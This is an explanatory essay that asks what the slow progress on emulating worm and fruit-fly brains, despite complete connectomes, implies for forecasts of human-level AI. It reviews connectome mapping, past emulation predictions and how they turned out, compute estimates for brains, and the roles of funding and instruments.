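# What Slow Progress on Emulating Worm and Insect Brains Implies for AI Forecasts

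## Worm and fly brains, and how forecasters use them

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons (nerve cells). Biologists published a map of its nervous system in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the animal. A faithful emulation is a computer model that behaves like the worm because the same things happen inside it. The adult brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons. Researchers published a map of it in 2024, and nobody has faithfully emulated the fly either. Meanwhile, AI has advanced without copying brains. Its most capable programs are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

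People who forecast when AI will match human abilities have often reasoned from biology, partly because the human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. The contrast between slow progress on emulating small brains and faster progress in AI therefore matters to them. It might mean that brains are far more complicated than their neuron counts suggest, and that human-level AI is further off than it looks. Or it might mean very little, since the AI systems that made this progress didn't need a map of a brain.

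### What a connectome is

A neuron takes in signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. Most signals cross chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less active. Some neurons also share gap junctions, or electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from cell to cell. Many neurons signal in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses. The worm is unusual in that only a few of its neurons seem to spike, while others, such as its motor neurons, appear to use signals that rise and fall smoothly, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

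A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the simplest form of a fly brain's connectome as a matrix with about 139,000 rows and as many columns, one for each neuron. Each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them.

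Researchers make the map from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, take it out, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. Software then aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. Finally, people correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading that takes years even for a fly. The images contain little information about the receptors and ion channels that govern how a cell responds. They also capture one animal at one moment, so they cannot show how its connections change with experience.

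### The maps so far

John White and colleagues took 15 years to map the worm's nervous system. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too limited for the job, so they traced neurons by hand in coloured ink on printed micrographs. The map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts with muscle. It combined data from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male), which made sense only because the wiring differs little from worm to worm. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten datasets from individual worms since then, so reliance on a single unreliable map does not explain why the worm has not been emulated.

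Mapping the fly brain had to wait for better microscopes and for AI that could do most of the tracing. In 2020, a team that included Google researchers released a map of half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons from one female and 54.5 million synapses between them.

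A brain map stops at the neck, though, so it leaves out the neurons that drive a fly's legs and wings. Those are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord. The Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Wilson helped lead one of two projects that published maps in 2026 joining brain and cord in a single animal. That map, of a female, appeared in June. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They cut the animal into 7,010 sections and expected to find about 160,000 neurons. They have reconstructed 155,916, some only roughly, and 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years on the work.

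The male map followed in the journal *Cell* in September. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) counted 166,691 neurons in their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and reported 13 months of imaging and about 44 person-years of proofreading. The map is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

These maps are "complete" in the sense that they include nearly every neuron, but many synapses are not yet tied to a neuron at both ends. In the male fly map, about 40 per cent of the synaptic connections that the software detected have a proofread neuron at both ends. In the female brain-and-cord map, 18 per cent have an identified neuron at both ends. The gaps may matter less than they appear to, since Bates and colleagues found that synapse counts between matching cell types agreed closely with those in other fly maps.

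The next animal in line is the larval zebrafish, a vertebrate with a brain small enough to map in full and a body transparent enough for a microscope to record its neurons' activity. In 2026 a collaboration between Google, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia finished a draft map of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish, together with recordings of activity in the same brain. Google Research's *Open datasets* lists it as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, but the project's own page, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, describes the work as unfinished, with annotators still partway through about 35 person-years of proofreading.

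In mammals, researchers have mapped only very small pieces of the brain. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain. The equivalent human reconstruction holds about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders have fully checked 104. The neuron counts below are the round figures in the web edition of the survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. That edition gives a lower count for the zebrafish than the new draft does.

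| Animal | Neurons | State of the connectome in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system (1986); about ten datasets from individual worms since |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Draft of the whole brain (2026); proofreading continues |
| Fruit fly, adult brain | about 140,000 | Whole brain (2024); brain and nerve cord together, female and male (2026) |
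| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |

A fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as a worm's, and it took 38 years to get from mapping the worm's to mapping the fly's. A mouse's brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human's has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. Faster machines have made each neuron far cheaper to trace than it was in 1986, so the time between worm and fly is a poor guide to how long the next two steps will take. But a human brain imaged at a similar resolution would fill between one and three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and nobody has a plan to do it soon.

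### Simulation and emulation

To run a connectome on a computer, researchers must add information the map leaves out about how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits, and how each cell responds to its inputs. They can measure these properties in living animals, guess them, or adjust them until the model produces some lifelike behaviour. A connectome-constrained model is a network that takes its connections from a connectome and whose unknown parameters are assumed or fitted in this way. Such a model may produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, so the field distinguishes two kinds of success.

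A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there is none. Because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, a model can fit the whole text and still misrepresent the writer.

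The "chosen level of detail" in the definition could be whole neurons, the branches of each neuron, or individual molecules. Nobody knows which level a faithful copy needs, and this uncertainty causes much of the disagreement over how to interpret the work on worms.

What would a model need before it counted as an emulation at all? Zanichelli and colleagues set five conditions for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

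- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, the simplest kind of spiking model, in which a cell has no shape and merely adds up its inputs until it fires.
- It runs on the timescale of neuronal spikes.

Whole brain emulation means emulating an entire brain, with nearly all its neurons included. One edition of the survey sets the threshold at 90 per cent of neurons and the other at 95 per cent of both neurons and brain volume, but the difference doesn't affect the debate about worms or flies.

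The five conditions for a minimal emulation are fairly undemanding. None requires synapses that change with experience, so a minimal emulation could be a brain that never learns. A model that meets all five may still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues assess faithfulness separately, by measuring how well the model's predictions match the real animal. The claim that nobody has emulated a worm or a fly is about faithful emulation, so the existence of models that crawl or groom on a screen doesn't disprove it.

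The same survey describes worm emulation as a field only now beginning to gather the data it needs for meaningful progress. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and three co-authors, 2026) notes that many biological parameters of the fly's nervous system and body remain unknown, as does much about how the two connect. Computing power isn't holding either project back, since a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

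### Three uses of biology in forecasting

Some forecasters treat emulation as a route to AI. If engineers could scan a human brain in enough detail and run the copy, they would have a machine with human abilities without first having to understand how those abilities work. Zanichelli and colleagues list a similar idea among the motives for their field, along with the hope that an AI built on our own architecture would be easier to align with human values. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive this way have to estimate when the scanning, modelling and hardware will be ready, and the worm is the natural first test. The lack of a faithful worm emulation after forty years plainly counts against forecasts of an early human emulation.

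Other forecasters use the brain only as a reference point. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) per second, and use the figure to estimate how much compute advanced AI will need. Quantities borrowed from biology in this way are called biological anchors. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used several of them to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This method works without copying a brain, but it needs a conversion factor, the amount of machine compute that does the same work as a given amount of nervous system.

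Estimates of the computing power equivalent to a brain vary widely, even when the task is only to run a model of the brain. For a mouse, one edition of the survey gives about 0.1 petaFLOP per second (10<sup>14</sup> operations) and the other gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP per second, which is fifty to a hundred times as much, though both give the same 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. For a human brain, the web edition gives about 10 exaFLOP per second, or 10<sup>19</sup> operations. These figures are for simulating neurons one by one, and a machine that did the same work by other means might need much less computing power, or more.

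Forecasters also use animals as stages of capability. An animal milestone is a claim that AI has reached, or must first reach, the level of a named animal. For example, someone might claim that today's robots are at the level of an insect, or that a machine as able as a mouse has to come before one as able as a person. The worm and the fly are the lowest of these stages. A machine might do everything a fly can do without containing a copy of a fly's brain, so the lack of worm and fly emulations does not show that AI has yet to reach the first stage.

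These uses depend on three separate questions: when a brain can be copied, when a machine can match what a brain does, and how much compute either takes. Arguments from the worm tend to go wrong by using evidence about one question to answer another. For example, "We cannot even copy 302 neurons, so human-level AI must be far away" draws a conclusion about matching from evidence about copying. That inference needs a further premise, perhaps that matching a brain requires copying it, or that whatever makes the worm hard to copy also means its abilities take a lot of compute to reproduce. The premise may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

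### Four views of the contrast

One view is that brains are harder to copy than their size suggests, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons and their chemistry do, and that forecasts based on neuron counts therefore underestimate the computing power needed. Another is that worm and fly emulation has been slow because data are missing and there has been too little money to collect them, so the delay is due more to funding and instruments than to the brains themselves. Others hold that once machines have roughly the computing power of a brain, training can produce the brain's abilities without anyone copying it. The most sceptical view is that neither the difficulty of copying a brain nor the size of its computation can be used to predict when engineers will find a method that works.

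Some of these views are compatible. A person can blame missing data for the delay in emulating the worm and also believe that brain-scale compute is enough for AI, and many who expect AI soon hold similar views. But nobody can consistently believe both that the brain's computation gives a usable date for AI and that biology gives none.

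## The view that brains are harder to copy than their size suggests

The worm's nervous system is probably the easiest to copy. Biologists have named each of its neurons, its transparent body lets them watch the cells at work under a microscope, and computers could already run a network of that size when the wiring diagram was published. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. People who hold this view reason that if no one has managed the easiest case in forty years, copying a human brain must be a very long way off.

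### Kaufman's argument from the worm

Jeff Kaufman made this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. He had searched for attempts to simulate a whole worm and found three: one at the University of Oregon (about 1997), the Perfect C. elegans Project (about 1998) and one at Hiroshima University (about 2004). None had got far. The Hiroshima worm did back away when its makers "poked" it on the head, but they had used machine learning to find connection strengths that worked, rather than measuring those of a real worm. Kaufman had expected to find successes. Finding none, he concluded that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away.

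When a reader asked where the figure came from, Kaufman explained his calculation. Simulating the worm had taken 25 years so far and might take another ten. Simulating a person seemed to need perhaps 100 times as much discovery and innovation, which gives 3,500 years. He expected early successes to attract more researchers, which might speed up the work tenfold and reduce the estimate to 350 years.

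He soon reworked the post as *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). This version counted only the 15 years or so in which people had been trying to simulate the worm, and the answer fell to 250 years. Kaufman now stressed the "huge uncertainties" and retreated to a weaker claim, that he didn't expect anyone to be uploaded this century. (To upload an animal or a person is to emulate that individual's brain, memories included.)

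The result of this calculation depends mostly on the factor of a hundred, for which Kaufman had little evidence. One reader argued that most of the effort in the Human Genome Project had gone into developing the right methods, so its slow early pace was a poor guide to when it would finish. Kaufman replied that methods developed for worms would not carry over to people. Worms are thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once, their inputs and outputs are few enough to describe in full, their wiring stays fixed, and they don't learn much. He granted that this was not strong evidence.

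A different objection seems to me more damaging, because it holds even if neurons are complicated. If the hard part is understanding what individual cells do, nobody will emulate a worm until they are already close to emulating larger brains, because the same knowledge of cells applies to both. The long wait for the worm would then be most of the wait for larger brains, so multiplying it by a hundred would be a mistake.

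The worm may not even be the easiest case. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain such as the retina might be far easier, because physiologists knew so little about the worm's neurons. For many of its synapses, they didn't know whether the signal excites or inhibits. Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the animal, disagreed. He pointed out that nobody had a connectome of the retina, that biologists still argued about its cell types, and that producing a mutant mouse takes months while a mutant worm takes almost no time. Hayworth was judging ease by what physiologists already knew, while Larson was considering how much effort it would take to learn more.

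### A test for an uploaded worm

In 2014, news outlets reported that scientists had uploaded a worm into a robot. Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the OpenWorm team had built a robot based on the worm and shown that it could do some of the things a worm does. As far as he could tell, its builder had set every connection to +1 or −1. The values didn't come from any particular worm and couldn't change, so the robot couldn't learn. Real worms can learn, for example, that a certain temperature means food, and then seek out that temperature.

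He proposed a test in which researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way. They would then scan both groups and run the scans on a computer. It would be "good progress" if each simulated worm responded as its original did. The simulated worms should also be able to learn new things of the same kind.

This is a good test because the two groups have practically the same wiring. A model of a generic worm, however lifelike, will give the wrong response for one group or the other, so tuning a model until it looks right isn't enough to pass. The test is also stricter than the five conditions for a minimal brain emulation, none of which requires learning. Researchers have already done half of the experiment. A commenter on niconiconi's later LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), pointed to a study in which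 worms trained to react to a smell still remembered it after being frozen and revived. But nobody can read the memory out of the worm and put it into a model.

### How the predictions turned out

David Dalrymple, who was at MIT trying to emulate the worm, joined the 2011 discussion and was much more hopeful. He agreed that the connectome was not much help, comparing it to a circuit diagram with everything but the wires erased. He planned to stimulate single neurons with light thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and fit a model to the results. He expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

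When asked for a more precise forecast, Dalrymple put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020. The remaining 0.2 per cent covered a catastrophe that disrupted neuroscience (0.04 per cent) and the worm being so hard to simulate that it took eight years (0.16 per cent). Other readers suspected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Dalrymple agreed and added that knowing about the fallacy didn't make it go away.

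One sceptic in the thread gave a 90 per cent probability that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015. Ten years after the original discussion, niconiconi checked on progress and found no simulation that behaved like a worm.

| Prediction made in 2011 | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014 (76%) | Dalrymple | Wrong |
| The same by January 2020 (99.8%) | Dalrymple | Wrong |
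| Simulated worm in about ten years, so around 2021 | Kaufman | Wrong; he later wrote that it was "nowhere near on track" |
| No emulation of the worm by 2015 (90%) | Sceptical commenter | Right |
| No human upload this century | Kaufman | Still open |

Even Kaufman, who was pessimistic about emulating humans, was too optimistic about the worm. The one forecaster in the table who has been proved right was a sceptic who argued from the behaviour of PhD students rather than from biology. The sceptic said that they are wildly optimistic in their first year or two, and that Dalrymple would probably graduate with something far from his original goal. So the record is good evidence that people underestimate projects like this one, but weaker evidence about the cause. Dalrymple, who stopped partly for lack of money, admitted in the comments on the 2021 post that he had been overconfident about how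 easy the work would be, and even more overconfident that other people would carry it on.

niconiconi found the result discouraging and ended by repeating Kaufman's original "hundreds of years". Several readers thought this was the wrong lesson. One compared the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. An airliner first landed itself in 1964, and SpaceX landed a booster in 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised a rocket landing by 1980 and failed, would anyone have concluded that the feat was centuries away? Kaufman answered that the comparison missed his point. He had used the worm to date human uploading, which is more like using rocket landings to date a self-sustaining colony on Mars. Even if someone uploaded a worm in 2042, he would still expect the human case to take at least another 58 years.

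Another reader suggested that progress here comes in a step, where nothing works for a long time and then the last missing method arrives and a great deal works at once. On this view, a flat record only shows that the step hasn't come yet. The evidence partly fits. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can now record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago, yet no worm has been uploaded. But if nobody can see the step coming, there is no reason to expect it soon. Kaufman asked his critics whether they had a better way to date a technology that still needs many breakthroughs. He got back a checklist whose first item was whether the technology already works in a laboratory, and worm uploading doesn't.

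### From copying brains to building AI

Everything so far concerns when a brain can be copied. Kaufman's own inference was about uploading people, and he did not claim that the worm tells us when machines will match human abilities. To get from his conclusion to a forecast about AI takes a longer argument:

1. Decades of work have not produced a faithful copy of the simplest well-mapped nervous system.
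2. Copying a human brain, or understanding one well enough to rebuild it, is therefore a very long way off.
3. Human-level AI requires copying a brain or understanding how it works.
4. Human-level AI is therefore a very long way off.

The argument depends on the claim that AI requires copying or understanding a brain. Many optimists also believed this in 2011, though it sounds odd now. Kaufman opened his post by noting that the economist Robin Hanson considered emulation the most likely route to AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to overtake people by 2045. A passage in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* shows that his "game plan" was to reverse engineer the brain and run its principles on fast computers. Slow progress on the worm is a fair objection to a forecast based on that plan.

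Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote the best-known reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is not enough without matching software, and that such software first requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. They called the obstacle to this understanding the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

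AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs Allen and Greaves's argument premise by premise. It separates three ways of getting the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that even good scans are useless for duplicating a brain unless one also knows how its parts behave. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. The evidence from the worm supports Allen and Greaves on this point, because a map of its wiring has not been enough to copy it.

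Their case against building from scratch is much weaker. They said that AI research was far from the goal and not speeding up, and that the complexity brake applied there too. But the brake describes the difficulty of studying something that evolved. Engineers who design their own system choose its complexity, and they need a theory of the brain only if no other design will work. A commenter in the 2011 thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* similarly complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. AI Impacts added that "slow" and "far to go" don't establish that a field will miss a particular date unless someone measures both. Since then, AI has advanced by this third route. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) accepts in its title that AI can work without resembling the brain, which the neuroscientist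 Christof Koch calls "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe" in the article.

Some writers still argue directly from the worm to AI. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn and Cogburn claim that the worm shows we cannot create beings that think like humans. They base this on the premise that cognition cannot be separated from biology, which they draw from a proposal by the OpenWorm scientist Balázs Szigeti. He suggested that a simulated worm should have to fool an expert, which would require simulating its body and surroundings too. That standard is sensible for a copy of a worm, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine with no body could do some of the things that brains do. Learned systems now prove theorems without any biology. The Cogburns also conclude that nobody can simulate the worm because nobody has done it yet.

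### The argument from the brain's computation

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015). He accepted that AI need not replicate the brain in every detail, but thought most people left out far too much. The branches of a neuron produce electrical spikes of their own, so he modelled each cell as a small convolutional network, the kind of learned system then used to recognise images. Adding up the cells, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, a hundred times the figure in the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey. He called this a lower bound because it ignored what proteins and genes do inside the cell.

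The fastest supercomputer of the day managed about 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on a benchmark that Dettmers considered realistic. Its speed would have to double about 21 times to match his estimate for the brain. He put the date at 2037 if Moore's law held, 2053 at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and 2078 if slow networks between chips limited progress. He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic.

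These dates bear on AI only if a machine needs about as much computation as a brain does. Dettmers defended that premise by arguing that brains use so much energy that evolution must have heavily optimised them, and that it was "rather naïve" to expect to outdo an organ whose learning methods nobody understands. But programmers aren't limited to methods that cells can carry out. A fast Fourier transform, for instance, can compute a large convolution in far fewer steps than the direct method. A commenter on *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to Dettmers, said his analysis becomes a lot more reasonable if "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is replaced with "whole brain emulation". I think that's right, because most of his evidence is about what neurons do, which matters a great deal to someone copying them. Dettmers still expects no AGI, though his argument in *Why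 AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) starts from the physical reality of computation.

In a 2015 post, Dettmers warned readers to be very sceptical of any AI forecast that relies on brain simulations, because a simulation can reproduce a brain's activity without anyone learning what the activity is for. He was criticising optimists, but his warning applies equally to pessimists who cite failed simulations, so he would not have used the worm as evidence.

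The difficulty of emulating the worm also doesn't show that its neurons do a lot of computing, because much of what modellers lack would add little computation once they had it. For example, it may take years to measure whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but a program can store the answer as a plus or minus sign.

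## The view that the delay reflects missing data and money

People who hold this view don't think the failure to emulate the worm is good evidence about how hard the job is, because hardly anyone has tried, and those who did lacked instruments to measure what the neurons do. "Data was the limiting factor all along," wrote Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*. Modellers always had enough computing power, but they didn't know the worm's parameters. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026).

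### Nemaload's money

Dalrymple expected to finish Nemaload, his project at MIT, in two to three years. He later gave rough figures for its funding in comments on niconiconi's *Whole Brain Emulation*. Google's co-founder Larry Page provided on the order of $10,000, and then the investor Peter Thiel provided on the order of $100,000. Finishing the project would have taken about $1 million, but Thiel lost interest, and Nemaload had stopped by 2013.

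According to Dalrymple, hardly anyone continued the work between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into the problem for a month, and Dalrymple guessed that this made up 3 to 8 per cent of the worldwide effort. If he was right, the total for those four years was roughly one to six person-years, compared with 38.6 person-years for proofreading the female fly's brain and nerve cord.

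Dalrymple, who was no longer involved by then, cautiously explained why no laboratory had put a doctoral student on the project. He thought a biologist can build a career on a project that advances one narrow specialty, that will very probably produce a new explanation or a method other laboratories want, and that has a plausible link to a major disease. Nemaload fell short on all three. It needed advances in at least six fields, including worm genetics, optics, computer vision and automated experimental design. Complete success would have shown only that a worm's neural activity somehow encodes what the worm has learned, which most biologists already believe. Partial success would have been worth even less. A recording of half the neurons might reveal that a worm is searching for food, but a researcher can see that by watching the worm. The worm is also an unlikely choice for studying a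 human neurological disorder.

He is explaining why his own forecast failed, and some of his reasons amount to saying that the project was hard. A project that needs advances in six fields at once is hard on any budget, and funders may have stayed away because they doubted it would work. But the other two reasons are about what universities reward, which is unrelated to how complicated a worm is.

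Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, for animals of any size, and probably no more than 5,000 counting neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They say that failures like Nemaload's helped inspire focused research organisations, but nobody has yet founded one for the worm. These organisations are teams set up to carry out a single engineering-heavy project of a kind that academic laboratories handle badly.

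### The missing instruments

More money would not have solved everything in 2013. For decades, biologists had to measure a neuron's electrical properties by patch clamping, which means placing an electrode on the individual cell. The method is very accurate, but a researcher can manage only about three neurons at once, according to a 2025 essay in Asterisk by a scientist who is building a worm simulation. Patching a worm's neuron also requires cutting through the animal's tough outer layer and holding the worm still, so nobody can do it while the worm crawls.

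The alternative is calcium imaging, in which biologists watch the neurons through a microscope. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it is active, so they engineer worms whose neurons make a protein that glows as calcium rises. The method became much more useful after a team at Janelia developed the GCaMP6 proteins between 2013 and 2015, which were brighter and more sensitive than earlier ones. Microscopes also had to become faster. A confocal microscope scans a sample point by point, which is too slow to follow a whole nervous system, whereas a light-sheet microscope illuminates an entire plane at once. Light-sheet microscopes had existed since the 1990s, but the early ones were poor at capturing fast processes inside cells. Two faster designs, DiSPIM and SCAPE, arrived in 2014 and 2015.

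Recordings show which neurons are active together, but not which ones drive the others. To find that out, researchers have to activate one neuron and watch the rest. Optogenetics lets them do this by giving neurons a protein that responds to light. Biologists first used it in worms in 2005, but it is hard to combine with calcium imaging because the light for one can interfere with the other. In 2021, Dalrymple still couldn't find a published study that recorded from the whole nervous system while stimulating single cells in a controlled way, a combination he believed a working model required. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2023 researchers had bred a worm that avoids the interference and had measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head.

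This history supports the view fairly well. Dalrymple named a missing tool, other people built it, and they then collected data that nobody could have collected in 2013. But the tools are still not good enough, and the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons. Schons blames the worm's movement, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. He concludes that a small animal can be harder to record from than a much larger one. If so, part of the delay comes from a problem with the worm's movement that people modelling mouse brains don't face.

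### Plans to measure every neuron

Engineers can simulate a microprocessor if they have a list of its components and know how each component's output depends on its inputs. Biologists already have such a list for the worm, and Haspel and colleagues, a group of 37 researchers, propose to measure the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell. This function gives a cell's output from its own state and the activity of all the cells that influence it, including those that act through chemicals released outside synapses.

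They suggest doing it roughly as follows:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive activator, so that a typical worm has about two such neurons.
2. Paralyse the worms and place them ten at a time under a fast light-sheet microscope.
3. Flash a light to activate those neurons, and record calcium throughout the nervous system about ten times a second.
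4. Identify every neuron by a built-in colour code, and pool the results from many worms.
5. Fit a function to each cell, then connect the functions to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

A single setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. The group calculates that this is enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairings of one neuron with another. But there are about 4.5 million possible trios, so the fitted functions would have to predict the effects of most larger combinations correctly without measurements of them.

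All this stimulation is needed because very different neurons can produce the same behaviour. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to work out how neurons interact from behaviour alone, or even from recordings of the neurons' spontaneous activity. That is why tuning the Hiroshima worm until it behaved correctly revealed so little about real worms. Haspel and colleagues propose that a thousand simulated worms, varied as real ones do, should react to any stimulation as a thousand real worms would. This standard leaves out learning, because their experiments last only minutes. A model that met it could still fail Kaufman's test, in which simulated worms must remember what the originals learned.

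Boyden and Konrad Körding, who both belong to that group, later published a more ambitious plan, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025). They object that existing datasets are too small and that the recordings, wiring and molecular data come from different worms. They would stimulate and record from living worms, then map the synapses and molecules of the same animals. This might show how a cell's molecules determine its behaviour, which would help with larger brains because nobody can record from all their neurons. They would test the resulting model, for example by removing an ion channel from it and comparing its behaviour with that of a worm lacking the same channel.

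The plans make it possible to test the view that the delay reflects missing data. If someone takes the planned measurements and the resulting model still doesn't behave like a worm, lack of data will be a much weaker explanation.

### The Human Brain Project

One brain simulation project, the Human Brain Project, did get a lot of money. The European Union launched it in 2013, and its founder, Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. It was supposed to receive €1 billion but received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023). When it ended in 2023, it had not simulated a whole human brain.

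Management was part of the Human Brain Project's trouble. In 2014, its leaders cut much of its cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and the board dissolved the three-person executive committee the following year. The work was also scattered across more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions, according to the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, and laboratories competed for grants in each of four phases. David Hansel, a neuroscientist outside the project, complained to Scientific American that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer. The project did produce useful science, including an atlas of about 200 brain regions and personalised brain models that doctors are testing in epilepsy surgery. The European Commission's expert panel gave a strongly positive verdict on the project as a whole, according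 to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*.

The project received about 600 times what Dalrymple said he needed, so money alone is not enough. Its outcome is weaker evidence against the claim about data, because in 2013 nobody had the instruments to map a human connectome or record every neuron in a human brain at any budget. Missing data also limits what a big computer can do. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, but they had to extrapolate its wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells.

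Supporters of this view can always say that a failed project spent its money on the wrong things, which risks making the view impossible to refute. The excuse is reasonable here, because the project tried to simulate the human brain before anyone had simulated a worm's. The project may also have made worm simulation harder to fund. Asterisk describes its failure as having cast "something of a stigma" on brain simulation.

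### The falling cost of maps

Effort has most obviously produced progress in mapping. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent larval zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron, and Schons gives the same figure for small animals such as flies. He also calculates how low the price per neuron must fall for a map of a whole mouse or human brain to cost about a billion dollars.

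| Map | Cost per neuron | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fly-sized brain, recent | $100 | $14 million |
| Mouse, price needed | $10 | $0.7 billion |
| Human, price needed | $0.01 | $0.9 billion |

The price fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, getting from $100 to one cent would take another 70 years. Mammalian neurons also cost more to begin with because they are larger and more branched. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron.

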